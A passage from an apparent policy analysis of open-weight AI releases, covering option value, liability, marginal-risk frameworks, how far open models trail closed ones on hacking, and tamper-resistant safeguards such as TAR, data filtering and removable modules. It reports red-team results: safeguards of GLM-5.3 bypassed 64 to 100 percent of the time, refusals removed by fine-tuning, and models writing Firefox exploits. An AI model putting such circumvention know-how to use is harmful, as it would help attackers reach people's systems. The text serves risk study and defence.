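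A presumption based on openness would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models and 140,000 of Meta's, according to AI Frontiers. Harris tried to exclude low-risk models from his proposed licensing scheme, but under his suggested criteria a model would count as higher risk if it had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train. Inkling 2 Mini, the model that wrote a flight simulator on a laptop, would count as higher risk on its parameter count alone.

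Most people who download these models also have lawful purposes, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge. That is very reassuring about fraud, because the damage grows with the number of fraudsters and each one adds little. It is less reassuring about attacks such as starting a pandemic or disabling a power grid, which a single person with the right tool might carry out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten million people downloaded a model and one in a million of them wanted to cause mass deaths. Those ten people would still need the skill and materials to succeed, and the model would have to make a real difference to their chances.

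A related objection is that restrictions bind only people who obey the law. Amodei raises this objection to proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, since the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies before publication, at least for developers the law can reach, because criminals cannot download weights that were never published.

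### The value of keeping the choice open

A theory that economists first developed for land gives some support to the premise that a mistaken release is worse than mistaken withholding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop a natural area if its value when preserved is not yet known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents their model in two periods. In the first, the owner either develops the land permanently or waits. At the start of the second, the owner learns how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth preserved, but can choose between the two only if they waited.

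The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having published a model will be worth 10 units in the second period if the model is harmless and minus 50 if it is dangerous. Withholding it is worth nothing in either case. The chance that the model is dangerous is 10 percent.

If the developer had to decide now, it would publish, because publication has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units and withholding has a value of zero. But a developer who waits can publish the model if it turns out harmless and withhold it otherwise, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 units. The difference of 5 units is the option value of waiting. Waiting also means giving up the benefit of publication in the first period, so the developer should publish immediately only if that benefit is more than 5 units.

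In general, let R be the second-period value of having released the model, W the value of having withheld it, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then:

Option value = E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W])

The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning them can always do at least as well as someone who chooses before. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes.

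Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The theory therefore would not support a rule that delayed every release for three months while nobody tested anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whether or not the owner develops the land. That assumption fits a laboratory test for dangerous capabilities, which the developer can run while the weights are private. It fits less well where people discover a model's dangers by modifying it in thousands of ways after release, since waiting would reveal little about those dangers. A staged release, which Thinking Machines Lab favours, could reveal some of them while the company still controls the weights.

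Withholding model weights can also do lasting damage. The OECD notes in its discussion of option value that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, can be irreversible. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a handful of companies that they cannot inspect or control. If an economy came to depend on closed services, companies might find it hard to switch to open models later. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a three-month delay for one model would add very little to that dependence. Delays would matter more if every capable open model faced them repeatedly and reached users only after better closed models had taken its customers.

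The balance also changes with capability. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models capable enough that their open release would cause many deaths. Its author would not advocate releasing them, but thinks that people concerned with even larger risks, such as human extinction, should not campaign against their release. The author expects release to do more harm than good at higher levels of capability. The premise is therefore much more persuasive for a model that might cause a catastrophe than for open models in general.

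### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple inequality shows when it makes sense to delay a release for testing. Let b be the monthly benefit of having the model open, and T the number of months that testing takes. Let p be the chance that the model has a dangerous capability. L is the harm that release would add if it does, after subtracting any benefits, and e is the share of that harm that testing averts, because the developer then fixes or withholds the model. Waiting costs b × T and averts p × e × L on average, so it is worthwhile if:

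p × e × L > b × T

Suppose, using invented figures, that an open model would bring benefits of $50 million a month and that testing takes three months, so waiting costs $150 million. Suppose also that the chance of a dangerous capability is 1 percent and that testing would prevent half the harm.

| Added harm if the model is dangerous (L) | Average harm averted (p × e × L) | Cost of waiting (b × T) | Net result of waiting |
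|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $150 million | Gains $350 million |

The costs and benefits of waiting are equal if the harm is $30 billion. Two people could agree about the model's benefits and the quality of the tests and still disagree about the delay, because one imagines a costly series of cyberattacks and the other a pandemic. The quality of the tests also matters, since even if the harm is $100 billion, waiting is worthwhile only if testing averts more than 15 percent of it.

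Now suppose that a blanket rule delays 1,000 models for three months. One is the model in the table's second row, and the other 999 are harmless and would each bring benefits of $1 million a month. Delaying those 999 costs almost $3 billion. The delay averts $500 million of harm on average, so the rule loses about $2.65 billion overall. A rule that covered only the risky model would gain $350 million. The blanket rule would break even if the added harm were about $630 billion.

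The result changes if harmless models can leave the class quickly. If a reliable first check took one day, delaying the 999 would cost about $33 million, and the rule would produce a net gain of more than $300 million, ignoring the cost of the checks. A presumption against open release could therefore cost little if developers of weak models could rebut it in a day, but it would be very expensive if they had to spend months assembling a safety case.

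The inequality leaves out some harms, such as those of wrongly classifying a harmless model as dangerous. Also, no one can measure p or L with much confidence for a new kind of danger. The inequality is more useful for checking whether a proposed rule depends on implausible numbers than for judging a particular model.

### Liability or regulation

If developers expected to pay for all the harm their releases caused, they would have reason to do these calculations themselves. Economists have studied whether the law can make injurers pay for harm from other dangerous activities. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

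Regulators who know less than the people they regulate may require the wrong precautions. Strict liability, under which an injurer pays for harm however careful it was, requires the state to know less. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a court has to measure only the harm that occurred, while the injurer weighs the cost of precautions itself. The developer of an open model usually knows most about how it trained the model and what its tests found. Government specialists may know more about biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and neither group can foresee everything that strangers will do with the weights. On grounds of knowledge, liability is therefore better than regulation for most harms, but not for the few where officials have expertise or secret information that developers lack.

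Inability to pay is a reason to regulate before harm occurs, because liability gives a developer too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the damage it might cause. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm with $100,000 in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage, so it could lose at most a tenth of that damage. Similarly, a developer worth $2 billion that might contribute to a $100 billion catastrophe would face only 2 percent of the loss, and a volunteer group would face practically none. But many of the leading open models come from large companies, such as Meta and Alibaba, that could pay for much more. For ordinary harms, such as a fraud that costs victims a few million dollars, inability to pay is a weak reason to regulate these companies.

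Developers may also never face a suit. An attacker who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer, and investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. If they can, it may be a derivative several steps removed from the original, whose developer may be in another country. Harris wrote in 2023 that it was "unclear at best" whether anyone was liable under existing law for harm that open models enable. AI Frontiers argues that this uncertainty discourages open release because developers fear indefinite liability. Uncertain liability could deter a cautious company from a useful release while doing little to restrain one that expects never to be sued.

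Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator must examine harmless products too. Reviewing each of the hundreds of thousands of derivative models in circulation would be enormously expensive and add very little safety. Reviewing only the few most capable models each year would cost far less, and preventing one catastrophe could save many times that amount.

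Together, these considerations support rules before release for models that could cause more damage than their developers could pay for, and liability for the rest. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), also finds that combining regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

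Regulation need not put the burden of proof on the developer. A law could require developers to test powerful models and report the results, yet leave the government to justify any restriction. Buytaert favours this arrangement, arguing that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Where the burden falls matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Under Buytaert's rule the developer could then publish the weights, while under a presumption of risk it would have to keep them closed until it had better evidence. Option value favours the presumption if further testing is likely to settle the question soon and the possible harm is very large. If no test is likely to settle it, the presumption would keep the model closed indefinitely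 rather than delay its release.

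## How much risk open release adds

In the inequality for deciding when to delay a release, L is the harm that publishing a dangerous model would add. Estimating L requires comparing the harm with and without the open release, because a fraudster who uses an open model might have written the same emails with a closed one, or with no model at all. Researchers call this difference marginal risk.

### Marginal risk

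Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the additional risk of deliberate misuse that they bring, relative to closed models, older technologies or some other reference point. To put this in symbols, let H(S) be the harm to expect in a year from one kind of misuse, such as email fraud, when people have the set of tools S. For a model m:

Marginal risk of publishing m = H(S with m published) − H(S)

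If the developer would otherwise sell access to m, the second term should be H(S with m closed), because open release can add a lot of harm compared with the model not existing but very little compared with selling access to it. Both terms depend on society's defences, so the difference can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that provides accurate information about a dangerous pathogen. The model adds little risk if the same information is already on the web. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding such information, and they also doubt that information is the main obstacle to an attack.

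### Six steps for assessing it

Their framework adapts threat modelling, a method from computer security. Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email for a particular victim, shows how the framework's six steps work.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have. A lone fraudster and an intelligence agency would use a model differently.
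2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals wrote such emails long before open models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much damage they would do without them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If a filter catches a deceptive email equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, the model adds little. If the model lets criminals send more good forgeries than the filters can handle, it adds more.
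5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the new risk. Email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A fall in the cost of running models, for example, would change the estimate of how many emails a criminal could send.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps. The studies covered phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete, so they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this doesn't mean that they were wrong or that the risks were small.

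Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. Keeping a model closed also helped less than one might expect, since a request to find a flaw can look the same from an attacker as from a defender. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open model let someone with no skill make them of a chosen person on a laptop, and this was already happening.

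The hacking result describes the models of early 2024. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability since the institute began testing. The 2024 judgement therefore needs new evidence before anyone relies on it.

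Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only misuses that somebody has already thought of. A low marginal risk is therefore a strong argument for publishing a model but doesn't settle whether to publish it.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

The US government took the same approach. An executive order in October 2023 required a report on widely available model weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

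NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for comparable closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from those already published, since a restriction can do little about weights people already have.

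These three conditions help explain the recommendation. In 2024 it was very hard to show that any future model met all of them, because researchers mostly test models that have already been released. Under these conditions, evidence for a restriction would have to show that a future model posed substantially greater risks than the open models already available, and that closed models and ordinary tools did not pose the same risks.

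Many organisations that commented on the report supported marginal analysis. They included Meta and GitHub, which had a commercial interest in few restrictions, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These organisations could support the method and still disagree about the size of the risk.

Under the first condition alone, if an open model and a closed model were equally likely to help someone cause a disaster, neither would count as a marginal risk of openness. NTIA therefore added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that both kinds of model need managing. NTIA was analyzing whether to single out open models, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

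### One model against three baselines

The risk that open release adds depends heavily on the baseline it is measured against. One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. The model can build exploits without human help. Exploits are programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer.

Open release adds a great deal of risk compared with web search. A search engine can lead an attacker to a description of a flaw, but the attacker must still write the exploit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to write exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who lack the skill to write exploits gain the most, while experts gain less, mainly by saving time.

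GLM-5.3 adds no new ability compared with the best closed models, but its safeguards are weaker. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give it 160 points on the group's index of hacking ability, compared with 171 for the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their employer, Anthropic, sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar pattern in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks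 it received.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The fair comparison is with a closed model as it works in practice, including the ways people get around its safeguards. An attacker who had found such a way might still prefer an open model because it was cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with two Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models.

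GLM-5.3 seems to add the least ability when compared with the open models already available. GLM-5.2 had been out since June, and AISI found that it performed about as well as closed models from between November 2025 and February 2026. GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index falls between those of closed models from March and April 2026. The two organisations used different tests, but a rough comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 advanced open models by a few months of closed-model progress. Those months included the April jump, so the added ability may have been considerable even by this comparison.

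A law that exempted models with "no significant added risk" would settle little unless it named the baseline for measuring that risk. A developer trying to rebut a presumption of high risk would compare its model with the latest open one, while an opponent of the release would compare it with web search. The most defensible baseline is what would happen if the developer did not publish the weights. If the developer would sell access instead, the baseline is the closed version of the same model. If equally capable weights are already on the internet, the baseline should include them too, and refusing publication would achieve little.

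### When small steps add up

Comparing each release only with existing open models can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose a hypothetical regulator allows any release that adds less than $100 million a year in expected harm to what existing open models cause. If ten successive models each add $90 million, all ten pass, and expected annual harm rises by $900 million without anyone having decided to accept an increase of that size.

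The marginal risks of ten successive releases add up exactly to the difference in risk between the tools available before the first release and those available after the tenth. It is a mistake to check each one against a limit without also checking the total. Simultaneous releases cause a related problem. If two developers published equally capable models in the same week, each could correctly say that its own release made no difference given the other's.

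Open models advanced in such steps during 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, followed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated attacks. Kimi's gain over GLM-5.3 was equivalent to two or three months of closed-model progress, and its gain over GLM-5.2, which was less than six months old, was equivalent to at least four.

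A general rule on open release would apply to all ten models, so its effect is the whole $900 million of harm a year. One reply is that a regulator can control only the next release, and that refusing the tenth model would prevent $90 million of harm a year without removing the nine that people already have. This is a good argument only when the decision is about a single release.

Defences also change between releases. Email companies improve their filters and software companies repair flaws, so by the tenth release the first model may do much less damage than it did at the start. Adding up the original estimates would then exaggerate the total. This reply is weaker for harms such as fake sexual images, which an old image generator can make as easily today as on the day of its release.

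A regulator could also use two baselines, since the framework by Kapoor and colleagues allows comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the present one. Comparing a new model with the latest open models would show how much risk its release adds. Comparing it with the models available on a fixed date would show how far the total risk had risen since then. The regulator should not use the fixed date to decide individual cases, because after some years this would mean counting against a new model abilities that everybody already had. The fixed-date comparison would be more useful as a warning that defences need more money or that the limit on the risk added by each release is too generous.

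### How far open models trail closed ones

Any forecast of marginal risk depends on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026, and Barry measured it for Epoch AI in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Estimate | What the tests measured | Leading open model | Lag |
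|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Much of the difference between the two hacking estimates comes from when the count stops. AISI counted from the release of a closed model to the release of the open model that matched it. Barry counted up to October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. Stopping in August would shorten the lag by about two months, to four or five months, well inside AISI's range. Raschka measures the lag both ways for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, after another 29 days without a better open model.

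How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the task. On AISI's 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, it matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The longer task requires a model to keep a plan going as well as solve each problem, though AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. Barry's index covers a different mix of tasks. Epoch AI built it from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and some models' scores come from only a few of the benchmarks.

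Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the open model's score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Open models could lag by three months on that index and by longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

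Even for general ability, the measured lag between open and closed models varies with the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness. The lag can also almost disappear when a different index is used. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis index placed the model ahead of all but one closed model in October.

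All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the best models in existence. The figures also describe the best open model from any country. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a US rule that stopped only American releases would have left a more capable Chinese model available. Someone who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year, which may be the more relevant delay for a criminal working at home.

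### What the lag gives defenders

A lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump, only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and attackers who downloaded it had fewer unrepaired flaws to find than they would have had in April.

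The lag helps only defenders who have access to the closed model and the staff to act on what it finds. Once they find a flaw, the fix must still reach every computer that runs the software. Ament and colleagues call the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the patch gap. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who have not yet received it. GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits this way. A few months of warning may therefore be plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too little for a hospital with old equipment.

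For some harms, there is nothing to fix in advance. A school that knew a better image generator would be freely available in six months could warn its pupils, but it could not stop people from using their photographs. The hacking estimates also do not show how much time there would be to prepare for a model that helped with biological weapons. AISI says its results support no inference about other abilities.

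Past lags are also an unreliable guide to future ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and a company that relied on that estimate would have had less time than it expected in 2026. AISI's December tests suggest that the lag has since stayed about the same, while open models have become more capable. Even with a constant lag, the risk can grow, because attackers can download this winter whatever abilities closed models have this summer.

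How much a delay of months reduces the risk is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected that more attacks would have happened sooner, but that the nature of the risk would not have changed suddenly. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published at the end of the month after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, largely stands by this view, though Lambert was "nervous about it" and thought that "fine" might understate the disruption. If he is right that an early release mainly accelerates the risk, its marginal risk is the harm done in the months before an equivalent model would have appeared anyway. That harm could still be serious, because defenders will have repaired the fewest flaws by then.

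## Whether safeguards can survive open release

How much risk an open release adds also depends on whether a developer can publish a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones. People who download the weights can remove trained refusals, so researchers have looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive deliberate changes to the weights.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

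Suppose a model's training data includes papers on how viruses spread between mammals, and the developer later trains the model to decline questions about them. The refusal training changes how the model responds, but the information remains in the weights. An attacker only has to undo the refusal training, which doesn't require any knowledge of virology.

If the developer had left the papers out of the training data, the weights would contain little of this information. An attacker would need suitable texts as well as computing power to teach the model virology. Leaving the papers out may therefore protect for longer than training the model to refuse, but the protection isn't permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can at most make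 harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

A developer can also try "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose certain knowledge. This often seems to suppress the knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently reversed the effects of the leading methods within dozens of steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples. Training a large model from scratch takes many thousands of steps.

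### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make suppressed knowledge harder to recover. Their method, TAR, includes simulated attacks in the training itself. They applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The researchers suppressed the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with a simpler method.
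2. The computer attacked a temporary copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. It measured how far the attack had succeeded.
4. It adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while penalising any damage to the model's other abilities.
5. It repeated this cycle 750 times with varied attacks.

The adjustments in the fourth step aim to reduce a weighted sum:

Total loss = a × (average success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to other abilities)

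How the researchers measured an attack's success mattered a great deal. When they penalised accurate predictions of the dangerous text, the model resisted the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered the knowledge. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked much better and eventually obstructed the whole attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the model against up to 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. They measured its knowledge of expert topics related to weapons with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25 percent.

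| Subject | Score with no safeguard | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Accuracy lost on other subjects with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

TAR kept the scores fairly close to what random guessing would produce, while the attacks reversed most of the other methods' gains. But TAR reduced average accuracy on other subjects from about 68 percent to 57 percent, which few developers would accept in a model that has to compete with others. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to extract forbidden answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

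Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison, partly because two other teams had since found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers had confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning for such methods, although developers of defences often report much more. TAR is good evidence that some resistance is possible. But O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, so resistance to several hundred would be a weak reason to publish a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

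### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data in two stages. They targeted biology that could stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. A keyword search approved documents with fewer than two terms from a list, which let through about 92 percent of the main training data. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then examine the rest and reject documents that seemed to contain the targeted knowledge. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. For the main phase of training, however, the researchers were stricter and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged.

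Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also failed to give them the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the leading alternatives. This matters because, as Özcan and colleagues warned, well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

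In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and assembling a set with truly dangerous information would probably take more expertise. That could stop a lone amateur, but a state weapons programme with its own virologists would already have the money and the texts.

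Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each easy for a model to answer from the abstract of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented models from answering this way. But no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

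A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, but a model might still explain it to a novice or combine it with twenty others. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding the right papers, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. By the same reasoning, filtering would do little to prevent fraud, since a convincing scam email takes the same writing skill as an honest one.

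### Confining knowledge to removable modules

A filtered model is also less useful to vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to ask about viruses. Anthropic describes filtering as a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic and the American company AE Studio have studied a way to train a single model whose dangerous knowledge the developer can detach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

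The method adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of an untrained model, with one set for each sensitive subject. The remaining weights form the core. When the model trains on a virology paper, it predicts the text using both the core and the virology module. Training then always adjusts the module, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, training always adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works equally well with or without one. As a result, most of what the model learns about virology collects in the virology module, and deleting the module removes it.

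Roland and colleagues measure performance by how much ordinary training would have produced the same result. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, modular training scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.61 on one of the deleted topics, compared with 0.96 and 0.65 for separate models trained on filtered data. Modular training also came close to filtering in a model with 800 million parameters, where the sensitive subjects included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, modular models fell further behind ordinary ones on the deleted subjects.

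Modular training clearly outperformed filtering when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled by subject, deleted subjects scored 0.60 under modular training and 0.85 under filtering, where lower is better. The virology module apparently still learned more from unlabelled virology papers than the core did, whereas filtering left those papers in the training data as ordinary text. No developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly, so this advantage could matter a lot in practice.

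A developer could delete the dangerous modules, publish the rest of the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers. The modules would have to be deleted, not just switched off, because a user could switch them back on. The advantage over filtering the training data is that one training run produces several versions, so a developer that wants only a single open model could filter its data instead.

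There is much less evidence for modular training than for filtering. Roland and colleagues tested it against fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the text O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of what someone could do with them. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. As of July 2026, Roland and colleagues described the work as preliminary, and Anthropic had not used it in its commercial models.

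Research on larger models has begun. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same kind of selective adjustment to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input.

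### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and the tests delayed the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

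The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers also compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese companies.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the version of gpt-oss given extra training to make it more dangerous beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. This version was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests some existing open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the more dangerous version was roughly level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. Extra training made little difference to hacking ability.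 The resulting version still scored below o3 and, like every other model tested, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in biology or hacking.

The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss to be dangerous, not the other open models, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with those models. gpt-oss may therefore have added even less risk than the scores suggest. But the added risk could also be greater, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples, better software around the model, or further training on the documents they had filtered out might have produced a more dangerous version.

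These documents were part of an effort to limit the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues may have got a stronger result because they removed nearly everything on a subject, which is much more drastic than halving a dataset.

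OpenAI's safeguards failed the test. The company released gpt-oss because it judged the model acceptable even without them, but that reasoning will no longer hold once a model is capable enough. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level, and that continuing to release them safely will probably require new methods.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

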